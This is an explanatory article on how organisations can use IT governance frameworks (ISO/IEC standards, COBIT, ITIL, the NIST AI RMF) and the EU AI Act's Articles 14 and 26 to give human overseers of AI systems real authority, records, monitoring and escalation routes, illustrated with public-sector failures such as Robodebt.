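# IT governance for human oversight of AI: the roles, logs, monitoring, escalation and management it needs

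## What human oversight of AI and IT governance mean

Human oversight of AI is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce the risks of its use. Hospitals, banks, employment offices and insurers use it as a safeguard, and laws increasingly require it. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives oversight duties to organisations that develop or use high-risk systems (the classes of AI system that carry the Act's detailed safety duties). IT governance, an older idea from management research, is the way an organisation allocates authority and accountability for its information technology and checks the results. Oversight depends on IT governance because an organisation can formally assign a person to oversee an AI system and still leave them without the information, time or authority to change anything.

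This happened in Poland's public employment services, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories from data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support a person got. Client advisers were the official supervisors and could override the algorithm's output with their own decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that heavy workloads, too little training and a lack of clear guidance on when to override hindered them. The display also made it hard to tell whether a classification fitted the person. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

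Other cases in the EDPS's collection went wrong for different reasons. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Australia's Robodebt debt-recovery scheme (2016 to 2019) compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and a mismatch often led to a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management had set targets that put volume ahead of accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

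*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this "fictional human oversight", meaning that a reviewer is formally in place but lacks the time, evidence or authority to scrutinise anything. It is unclear how common this is, because the article is a perspective piece without prevalence estimates and the EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failure. Still, it is hard to blame careless individuals in the EDPS cases, since in each one the organisation had set the conditions under which people worked.

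### Defining human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. A clerk who happens to notice a strange result is not overseeing the system, because oversight requires that somebody assign the role, train the person for it and give it a place in the organisation. Several people often share the work. An operator may watch single outputs while a domain expert handles borderline cases, developers follow the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors how operators and developers communicate.

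Human oversight consists of monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means observing the system's behaviour and outputs, individually or in aggregate, and comparing them with a benchmark such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervening means acting on the results. It ranges from correcting one output to redesigning the system, and includes escalation, which means passing a problem to someone with more authority or expertise.

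Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe, so an overseer's presence alone does not count. This test is hard to apply because an organisation would have to estimate how much harm the system would have caused without oversight, and Gaube and colleagues concede that standard evaluation methods may not be adequate. The test also leaves open how much to expect of the overseer. At the least, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is more demanding, because the overseer has to spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The most ambitious aim is what they call synergy, where the person relies on the system when it is right and corrects it when it is wrong, so that the two together do better than either alone.

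Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, had earlier asked what must be true of the overseer for any of this to work. They arrived at four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that the overseer has some action available that would really avert the risk;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise the risk and pick the right action;
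- self-control, meaning the ability to decide on that action and follow it through, which a dull enough job can undermine;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

Ofqual's advisory group lacked causal power. Poland's advisers could override the system but often knew too little to do so well, and where managers banned overrides, the advisers lost causal power too. Robodebt differs because, according to the EDPS, staff had both the theoretical power and the understanding to stop a bad notice, but their targets gave them other intentions.

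An overseer needs more than a dashboard to have epistemic access. Gaube and colleagues break successful monitoring into steps: the relevant signals must be available in time, and the overseer must notice them and then interpret them correctly. A warning in another department's software is not available to the overseer, and one on a cluttered screen may be available but go unnoticed.

### The task layer and the oversight layer

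Gaube and colleagues separate the work an AI system does from the work of watching it. Their task layer contains the task, the AI system, any people who use it and the organisational rules around them. The oversight layer has its own task, which is to reduce risk, as well as its own staff and rules, and often its own technology.

They illustrate the split with radiology. In the task layer, an AI tool analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score. Radiologists or emergency clinicians review what it flags and make the urgent decisions. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits those decisions, clinical safety officers watch for drift (a change in the tool's performance over time), and software records diagnoses and flags possible errors. The hospital has to provide time to review outputs, communication channels between front-line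 and senior radiologists, and a clear division of responsibility between the senior radiologist and the safety officer. One person can hold several of these roles. A radiologist who reads a scan with the tool works in the task layer, but moves into the oversight layer when overriding a wrong finding or reporting a pattern of wrong findings.

The oversight layer usually needs dividing further. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the system or the way people work with it; a designer who notices drift and eventually retrains the model is doing this. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations, and the example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. (Gaube and colleagues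 describe compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, which sits oddly with that example, since patient reports presumably arrive after the event.)

People doing one of these kinds of oversight have to report problems they cannot resolve themselves to people doing another. A radiologist can correct a single false alarm alone. If false alarms keep occurring in one group of patients, the radiologist has to tell a governance committee, which can restrict the tool to certain patients, or a clinical lead, who can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor.

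Not everyone would call all of this human oversight. Sterz and colleagues exclude performance monitoring and engineering decisions, even when the overseer also does this work. In a talk included in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out that the AI Act's concept is also narrow. It covers oversight during use by someone who can intervene in the system's operation, for instance by stopping it or overriding its output. The narrow sense makes it clear who the overseer is, but oversight in this sense risks missing failures that no single case reveals. Someone who sees one rejected application at a time cannot tell that the system rejects one group more often than another. The wider sense is therefore more useful for an organisation that has to control the risk.

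### In the loop and on the loop

Two common phrases describe a person's role in an AI system's decisions. With a human in the loop, a person approves each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. In examples from the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), a doctor who confirms each possible tumour that an AI system detects in X-rays is in the loop, and a bank analyst who can review and reverse an AI system's blocks on suspicious transactions is on the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds two terms, "out of the loop" for systems that run without direct human input and "in command" for people who determine what the AI does at a high level.

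The meaning of "in the loop" varies, which matters once a policy relies on the phrase. Lauber-Rönsberg equates it with human approval of the output. An EU expert group's 2019 definition, reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, requires only the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, which the group said is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. If a person could stop any decision but in practice looks at none, the system arguably meets the expert group's definition but clearly fails Lauber-Rönsberg's.

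The two phrases also do not indicate how much the person contributes. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers were in the loop because they made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated when the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Frequent agreement does not prove that this happened in Durham, since the tool may often have been right, but it does make a signature on every decision weak evidence of oversight.

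### IT governance

IT governance covers questions such as who may suspend the CT tool and who answers for it if nobody does. Weill (2004), in *Don't Just Lead, Govern*, defines it as specifying decision rights and accountabilities to encourage desirable behaviour in the use of IT. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision, such as whether to approve, change or stop a system. Weill also recognises input rights, which let a person contribute to a decision but not make it. Accountability means that people answer for the part they played.

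Governance means deciding who makes each type of decision, whereas management means making particular decisions. Weill compares governance to the work of a chief financial officer, who designs the rules on who may make financial decisions and how they answer for them, but does not sign every cheque. A hospital board is governing when it gives the clinical lead authority to suspend the CT tool, and the clinical lead who suspends it is managing. Weill's book with Jeanne Ross reduces governance to three questions, which the University of Nottingham's *What is ICT Governance?* summarises: what decisions must an organisation make, who should make them, and how does it make and monitor them?

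According to Weill, every enterprise has some form of IT governance, but enterprises differ in whether anyone designed it. *A Matrixed Approach to Designing IT Governance*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that in a study of almost 300 enterprises, only about one in three senior managers knew how their company governed its IT.

Some evidence suggests that good IT governance increases profit. Weill surveyed 256 enterprises in 23 countries and found that, among firms with the same strategy, those with above-average governance had profitability more than 20% higher than those with poor governance. This is a correlation, and the measure of governance was the chief information officer's own assessment. The finding also does not directly show that better IT governance makes an AI system safer. The case for using IT governance in oversight is that overseers often lack authority,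 and IT governance is a method for assigning it.

Researchers usually divide the means of IT governance into structures, processes and relational mechanisms. *Analysing the Impact of Enterprise Governance of IT Practices on Business Performance* (De Haes and Van Grembergen, 2010) bases its definition on this division, and *Enterprise Governance of IT* (De Haes, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) still uses it. Structures are the bodies and posts that hold authority, such as a steering committee or a named system owner. Processes are the routines through which they exercise it, such as approvals and performance reviews. Relational mechanisms, such as training and regular contact, help business and technical staff understand each other. The hospital's governance committee is a structure, its procedure for reporting a suspected misdiagnosis is a process, and the working contact between front-line and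 senior radiologists is a relational mechanism. A hospital could have the committee and the procedure but receive no reports if front-line staff believe that nobody wants to know about errors.

### System and managerial capabilities

Authority is of little use if the technology cannot carry out the decision. *Navigating the Complexities of Human Oversight for AI* (Uba and Böhmann, 2025), a literature review, therefore distinguishes system capabilities from managerial capabilities. System capabilities are what the technology must be able to do for oversight to work, such as record events or halt safely, and managerial capabilities are what the organisation must be able to do, such as assign roles, train staff or escalate.

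The difference shows in what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to influence the system. Their examples include a stop button that malfunctions and a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. The overseer is powerless in both cases, but an engineer can repair the button, while only management can change the workplace. Poland's employment services had both kinds of problem. Better software might have made the classifications easier to assess, but it would not have lifted the local bans on overriding them.

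The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, covers both sides too. It includes override buttons that operators can reach easily and formal authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The EDPS also considers a system's design deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, and advises keeping such a system out of production until its developers or users have dealt with the risks.

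In an invented example, an insurer's AI system decides 2,000 household claims a day and gets 3% of them, or 60, wrong. Nothing distinguishes those 60 claims from the rest. To find and correct them, the insurer needs system capabilities, including a record of what the system decided and on what information, and a way to hold or reverse a decision. It also needs managerial capabilities: people with the right to reverse a decision, enough time to examine claims properly, and a route to whoever can change the system when the same mistake keeps happening. Someone must also hold the decision right over whether 60 wrong decisions a day is acceptable, because an overseer who reviews claims one at a time cannot settle that.

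## What IT governance frameworks contribute

An organisation that needs to assign override rights, keep records and set up escalation can draw on existing IT governance frameworks. Standards bodies and professional associations have published guidance on governing IT since the 1990s, and several have extended it to AI. ISO/IEC 38500 and ISO/IEC 38507 are for boards, COBIT and ITIL are for those who manage and run IT, and ISO/IEC 42001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework cover AI across the whole organisation. All are voluntary, and human oversight takes up only a small part of each.

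### Boards: ISO/IEC 38500 and 38507

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 38500, a standard on IT governance for governing bodies such as company boards. The first edition appeared in 2008 and the current one in 2024. In its model, the governing body evaluates how the organisation uses IT, directs managers through policies and plans, and monitors whether the results match them. The 2024 edition also includes engaging stakeholders, according to *ITIL AI Governance* (2025), a guide from PeopleCert, which publishes ITIL.

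At the invented insurer, the board would evaluate whether 60 wrong claim decisions a day is tolerable, direct managers to keep errors below a set limit, and monitor the resulting error figures. The board would not review individual claims, but without its limit, the overseers would have no agreed benchmark for deciding when the system is too unreliable to use.

ISO/IEC 38507 (ISO/IEC, 2022) applies the model to AI. The governing body stays accountable for everything the organisation does, including decisions made through AI, and it cannot delegate that accountability or hold the AI system responsible. Its members can face a penalty, removal from office or legal action if inadequate care, training or oversight allows problems to arise. Under this rule, Robodebt's leadership would have had to answer for the volume targets itself, whatever the staff who processed the notices did.

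Later clauses deal more directly with the individual overseer. Unified Compliance's *Establish, implement, and maintain human oversight over artificial intelligence systems*, a catalogue entry, quotes a passage from clause 6.2 about having the authority to make a decision, or knowing whom to ask for one, and knowing whom to report back to. Clause 6.3 adds that the level at which someone makes a decision should match the authority they hold, a test that Poland's local bans on overrides would have failed.

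The standard gives little more detail about the overseer's work. It leaves the choice of a particular AI system to management. It also uses "oversight" to mean monitoring whether the organisation carries out its policies, which is closer to a board supervising managers than to a person examining a doubtful claim. A company could therefore have good board oversight in this sense and still give its claims reviewers only two minutes per case.

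### Managers and operators: COBIT and ITIL

COBIT gives managers more detail. ISACA, an association for professionals in IT audit and governance, first released it in 1996 to help financial auditors deal with computer systems. The current version, COBIT 2019, has five domains:

- Evaluate, Direct and Monitor, which contains the governing body's tasks;
- Align, Plan and Organise, which covers matters such as strategy, risk and staffing;
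- Build, Acquire and Implement, which covers new systems and changes to existing ones;
- Deliver, Service and Support, which covers daily operation, including incidents;
- Monitor, Evaluate and Assess, which checks performance and compliance.

COBIT describes each process by its inputs, activities, outputs and performance measures. The inputs and outputs are probably the most useful part for oversight, because defining them requires an organisation to specify where information goes next. If claims handlers at the insurer override the system 40 times in a week, the record of those overrides is an output of daily operation. Someone has to receive that record as an input to performance monitoring, and repeated faults have to reach the people who can change the system, otherwise the handlers will keep correcting the same mistake every week.

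ISACA argues that COBIT suits AI because it covers a system's whole life cycle and ties the system to business objectives. In a press release for its white paper on COBIT and AI, ISACA also promises that organisations which apply COBIT's risk guidelines can keep AI systems "reliable, compliant, and ethically sound". ISACA offers COBIT certificates, so this strong claim needs independent evidence. ISACA's earlier *Empower Auditors to Think Big Picture on AI* gives the more modest advice that a less sophisticated system is sometimes the better choice because people can control it more easily.

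ITIL is guidance on IT service management, the practice of running IT as a set of services of agreed quality. Organisations that follow it usually already have a service desk and routines for handling incidents and approving changes, which an overseer can use to report a fault. For AI, PeopleCert recommends moving from approval to guardrails. People set the boundaries within which the system acts alone and the conditions that require a person to step in, such as high risk, a sensitive decision or a low confidence score (the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right). PeopleCert's reason is that people cannot approve each decision quickly enough when a system processes thousands of loan applications an hour.

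This argument is weaker at lower volumes. The insurer could in principle have staff approve all 2,000 claims a day, so using guardrails instead would be a decision about cost. Guardrails also work only if the chosen conditions catch the errors. Since the insurer's wrong claims look like the rest, a rule that sends low-confidence claims to a person would miss most of them.

PeopleCert's guide also sorts organisations by how they use authority. In a directive organisation, staff need permission for decisions and must escalate any deviation. When this pattern fails, work typically stalls because approval does not come, and leaders see only filtered information. In a federated organisation, separate units hold delegated authority under a documented matrix of decision rights. An autonomous organisation relies on peer influence and has no formal monitoring. Real organisations mix these patterns,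 but the scheme helps predict problems. For example, a formal override right may achieve little in a strongly directive organisation, where using it looks like disobedience.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture. Map establishes what a system is for and what could go wrong, Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers the response to identified risks. Each function has numbered subcategories that describe outcomes. An organisation may choose which of these outcomes to pursue and how to achieve them.

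Three subcategories deal with human oversight directly. GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that define and separate people's roles in working with AI systems and in overseeing them. MAP 2.2 calls for documentation of the system's knowledge limits and of how people may use and oversee its output. MAP 3.5 calls for the organisation to define, assess and document its processes for human oversight. Assessment is the most demanding part of MAP 3.5, because an organisation can define and document a process that does not work. NIST does not specify how to assess a process or what result would be good enough.

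Other subcategories supply some of what an overseer needs. The four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions) are a convenient check:

- MANAGE 2.4 bears on causal power, since it calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system that performs in ways inconsistent with its intended use.
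- MAP 3.4, on the proficiency of operators, bears on epistemic access.
- GOVERN 4.1 promotes a "safety-first mindset", which might encourage the right intentions, although a slogan about safety would not have cancelled Robodebt's targets.
- Self-control has no obvious counterpart, and no subcategory deals with the boredom of checking outputs that are nearly always right.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation manages its AI. Its main clauses follow the same structure as ISO's standards on quality and information security, so a company certified to one of those standards can extend its existing internal audits and management reviews to cover AI. The European standards body CEN adopted the text without changes in March 2026.

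An accredited body can certify an organisation against the standard. The certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year, according to Dhiman's *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The standard's Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives, which cover areas such as AI policy, resources, data, use and supplier relations. The organisation does not have to adopt every control. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*, clause 6.1.3 requires it to determine which controls its risks call for and compare them with the annex. It then records its choices in a Statement of Applicability. A customer who wants to know whether a certified supplier keeps event logs should ask for that statement, because the certificate alone does not show this.

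NIST has published a crosswalk that matches its subcategories to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It refers to the controls by their numbers in Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing them. B.3.2 covers AI roles and responsibilities, B.6.2.6 operation and monitoring, and B.6.2.8 the recording of event logs. A few entries in the crosswalk pair a number with the wrong title. Under GOVERN 3.2, for instance, it lists B.3.2 as "Management review inputs", which is the title of clause 9.3.2.

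The crosswalk's matches for human oversight are indirect. It maps MAP 3.5 to processes for responsible design, technical documentation and information for users, which could help an overseer understand the system but do not put anybody in charge of it. None of the 38 control titles mentions human oversight, overriding or stopping, though the guidance under a title can cover more than the title suggests. ISO/IEC 42105, a draft standard with guidance on human oversight of AI systems, may fill this gap. ISO/IEC (2025) released the draft for comment until February 2026.

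### What the frameworks cover and leave open

The table lists six things oversight needs and the framework items that come closest to each. The last column shows what an organisation would still have to decide after adopting those items. A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system causes no further harm.

| Oversight need | AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Other frameworks | Left open |
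|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | GOVERN 2.1, GOVERN 3.2 | Clause 5.3; B.3.2 (roles and responsibilities) | ISO/IEC 38507, clause 6.3 | Who may override or stop a given system |
| Records | No subcategory on event logs | B.6.2.8 (event logs) | None specific | Whether the log includes overrides and the reasons for them |
| Monitoring | MEASURE 2.4 | Clause 9.1; B.6.2.6 (operation and monitoring) | COBIT's Monitor, Evaluate and Assess domain | Which change in the figures calls for action |
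| Stopping | MANAGE 2.4, MEASURE 2.6 | No control with this title | None specific | How fast, into what safe state, and who takes over the work |
| Escalation | MANAGE 4.3 | B.3.3 (reporting of concerns); B.8.4 (communication of incidents) | ISO/IEC 38507, clause 6.2; ITIL guidance | Deadlines, and who must respond |
| Competence | GOVERN 2.2, MAP 3.4 | Clause 7.2; B.4.6 (human resources) | None specific | Caseload and time per case |

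IT governance frameworks are strongest on authority and monitoring, which IT governance has always dealt with, and weakest on the overseer's daily work. Both NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 have a general item on resources, but an organisation can satisfy it while giving each reviewer too many cases.

Guidance from outside IT governance can be more concrete. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to log each override and the reason for it, give reviewers a manageable caseload and report test results to senior management. These three measures would have addressed much of what went wrong in Poland, and an organisation that adopts one of the IT frameworks would benefit from adding them.

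### One item at the insurer

A single line in a framework, such as MANAGE 2.4, can leave the organisation a lot of work. Suppose the invented insurer adopts it. Staff can't apply "inconsistent with intended use" without a number, so the board decides that the system may get at most 4% of claims wrong, or 80 a day. To estimate the error rate, staff re-examine a random 200 decided claims every day. At the usual error rate of 3%, they find about six errors.

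After a storm, the claims look different from those the system learned from, and the sample contains 14 errors, or 7%, which suggests about 140 wrong decisions a day. The claims operations manager has the decision right to disengage the system and does so, and new claims go to staff. But the staff can decide only 400 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 1,600 a day and reaches 8,000 after five days. Families with damaged roofs are waiting, and the manager comes under pressure to switch the system back on.

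The insurer had met MANAGE 2.4 because it had a mechanism and a responsible person who knew what to do. It had overlooked MANAGE 2.1, under which organisations take account of the resources they need and of viable non-AI alternatives. An older rule-based program that can settle simple claims would have made stopping much easier. An auditor who worked from the ISO/IEC 42001 items that the crosswalk matches to MANAGE 2.4 might also have missed this, because those items concern intended use, design processes and documentation, and the insurer's documents could all have been in order.

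### Research on the capabilities behind oversight

Frameworks start from the organisation and work towards the overseer. Uba and Böhmann, who separated system capabilities from managerial ones, started instead from human oversight and asked what it requires of an organisation. They systematically reviewed the literature from a socio-technical perspective, which considers people, organisation and technology together. They identified and categorised the challenges organisations face in setting up oversight and the IT governance capabilities it needs. They intend the results to help organisations examine their setup and readiness before introducing oversight. A literature review can identify what researchers consider essential, but it cannot show how much harm a given capability prevents.

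An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence Governance For Businesses* (Schneider, Abraham and colleagues, 2022), has a broader subject and covers overseers in less detail. Schneider and colleagues searched for articles on governing or managing AI within companies and found only 30 relevant ones among 1,627 hits, many of which were duplicates. Because these articles left large gaps, the researchers added a freer search guided by existing frameworks for IT and data governance. Their framework divides AI governance into the governance of data, models and whole systems. It also sets out whom the governance covers (a project, a firm or a wider network of firms) and by what means it works. They found plenty of research on who should hold authority over data but relatively little on who should hold it over AI.

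Schneider and colleagues' definition of AI governance also limits its use for oversight. They define it as the rules, practices and processes that ensure AI "sustains and extends the organization's strategies and objectives". By that definition, the insurer would govern its system well if the system cut costs as planned. Wrongly rejecting customers would count as a governance failure only if fair treatment were one of the insurer's objectives. Uba and Böhmann are closer to the purpose of oversight because they start from safe, accountable and compliant operation.

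### Whether to extend existing IT governance

One reason to reuse existing IT governance for AI is that AI systems are IT systems. They run as software, often inside applications that an organisation already governs, and they need access controls, change approval and incident handling like any other program. CMS's *Governance of AI by organisations*, a law firm's account of ISO/IEC 38507, gives this as the reason the standard treats AI governance as an extension of IT governance, even though conventional IT governance had struggled with some of AI's problems. Existing controls also come with people who know how to operate them, and use has already exposed some of their faults, such as wrong phone numbers in an on-call rota.

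Building a separate structure also has drawbacks. Dhiman describes organisations in which the security team pursues ISO/IEC 42001, engineers adopt the NIST framework and lawyers interpret the EU's AI Act, each with its own system inventory and oversight procedure. An overseer in such a company may find that the three departments have different rules on when to suspend a system.

Critics reply that IT governance assumes predictable software. A conventional program that passes its tests usually keeps giving the same output for the same input, so approval before release is evidence of how it will behave afterwards. An AI system can become less accurate when the cases it receives change, as the insurer's did after the storm, even if its code stays the same. Some systems also keep learning during use. ISO/IEC warns that existing controls may not suit AI because people make different assumptions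 when they delegate to a person than when they delegate to an AI system. Its example is an instruction to defer a credit repayment until after the holidays. A colleague would understand this in context, but it is too imprecise for an AI system to carry out correctly.

PeopleCert puts the criticism most strongly, writing that AI "blows traditional IT governance out of the water" and that adding AI extensions to existing practices is probably not enough. PeopleCert sells guidance, so it benefits if new guidance is needed, just as ISACA benefits if the old framework is sufficient. The two positions are closer than they sound, since PeopleCert also recommends adapting existing structures rather than replacing them. AI agents, which use tools and accounts to carry out tasks over several steps, may be even harder to govern with these frameworks. Dhiman compares ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework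 and the AI Act, and sees a widening gap between all three and such systems.

The other criticism is that certification examines processes, not outcomes. Dhiman notes that ISO/IEC 42001 governs how an organisation manages AI, not any specific system, so a certificate is no substitute for legal conformity. An auditor can confirm that the insurer has appointed and trained overseers and kept the minutes of its reviews, but this does not establish whether the overseers catch wrong claims. According to *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, checklists are simple but potentially ineffective, while empirical tests of whether oversight works take far more resources and depend on the context.

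On balance, the case for reusing IT governance frameworks is convincing for assigning authority, controlling changes, keeping records and handling incidents, because these tasks differ little between AI systems and other software. The case is much weaker for deciding when an error rate has become unacceptable and for checking whether people notice errors. Both were less necessary in traditional IT governance, so organisations will have to build processes for them largely from scratch.

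There is little direct evidence on the results of governance. Weill's survey measured profit, and Schneider and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Bhagat and Bolton that found a strong positive relation between governance and firm performance. Both are business outcomes, and neither indicates whether a governed or certified organisation makes fewer harmful AI decisions.

Research on accountability does not settle this either. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability in applications of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They found that researchers often refer to human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. Researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them, and the governance studies measured neither oversight nor the correction of harm.

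Better evidence would have to compare how many wrong decisions go uncorrected in organisations with and without a given framework. But a difference might arise because well-run organisations are more likely to seek certification. It would be more practical to follow one organisation before and after it adopts a control, such as a caseload limit for reviewers, and count the errors the reviewers catch.

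## What the law requires of providers and deployers

Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for some systems and divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for professional purposes. If a hospital buys a tool that detects bleeding in CT scans, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. An organisation that builds a system for its own use is both.

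The oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as medical devices, regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Others are high-risk because their intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's high-risk classification. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's draft guidelines base classification on the system's intended purpose and treat human oversight as a condition of compliance.

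The invented insurer's system for household claims would probably not be high-risk, because Annex III mentions insurance only for systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The insurer could still use the Act's requirements as a model, and data protection law would apply to it either way.

### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), reprints the article in full in a guide to human oversight.

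A provider can build a measure into the system where this is technically feasible, specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A stop button has to be built in, for example, but only the hospital can have a second clinician check doubtful scans. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
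- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Providers must enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that its system does not need all of them.

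The list gives overseers information and controls but does little to ensure that overseers use them well. For example, providers have to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but a person who knows about the bias can still rely too much on the system's output. The AAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, a commentary on the article, describes the overseer's ability to understand the information and act on it as a rather implicit requirement. That ability depends largely on the deployer, who chooses and trains the overseers.

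### Article 26: what the deployer must organise

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them in that work. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data suits the system's purpose, so a hospital, for example, should not give children's scans to a tool meant for adults.

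Deployers must also suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. They must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. This is stricter than NIST's MANAGE 2.4, which calls for a way to deactivate a system but does not oblige anyone to deactivate one.

Banks and insurers can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. An insurer that bought a system to price life insurance, for example, would still have to appoint competent overseers, but it could rely on its existing governance for monitoring. This avoids duplication, although it is unclear whether these general rules will lead firms to notice AI-specific faults such as drift.

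Poland's job-seeker algorithm predates the Act, but it shows how the two articles would divide responsibility. The provider would have been responsible for the display that made classifications hard to judge, since overseers must be able to interpret the output. The deployer would have been responsible for the local bans on overrides, because an adviser who may not override lacks authority. The heavy workload would have breached Article 26 only if "necessary support" includes enough time, which the article does not specify. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A provider can therefore specify that a trained person reviews every output, while the deployer decides how many outputs that person reviews in an hour.

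### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" is important. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always agrees with it, the rate stays at one in ten, and the second check adds work but no safety. In practice, the rate would probably fall between the two, because a blurred image that misleads one reviewer is likely to mislead another.

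The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the exception could remove the check where it matters most. When police search recorded material, Article 26 still prohibits them from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. They also generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority to search for a suspect in this way.

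### The 2026 amendment and the new dates

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The stated reasons include late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| System | When the oversight duties apply |
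|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as sorting job applications | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, including existing ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

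The rule for existing systems could exempt a lot of AI. An employer that starts using a CV-sorting system in November 2027 can keep using it without meeting the Act's oversight duties as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so an employer that buys the system in 2029 could be exempt too.

The EU's Official Journal dates Parliament's position on the amendment to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June. Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), confirms the 16 June date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service last updated in October 2026, wrongly gives 29 May as the adoption date, which may be a slip for 29 June. The regulation was signed on 8 July, the date it bears, and entered into force on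 27 July.

The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 will still require that overseers of high-risk systems have the necessary competence and training. Until Article 26 applies, the Act's only general training duty is the weaker one in Article 4.

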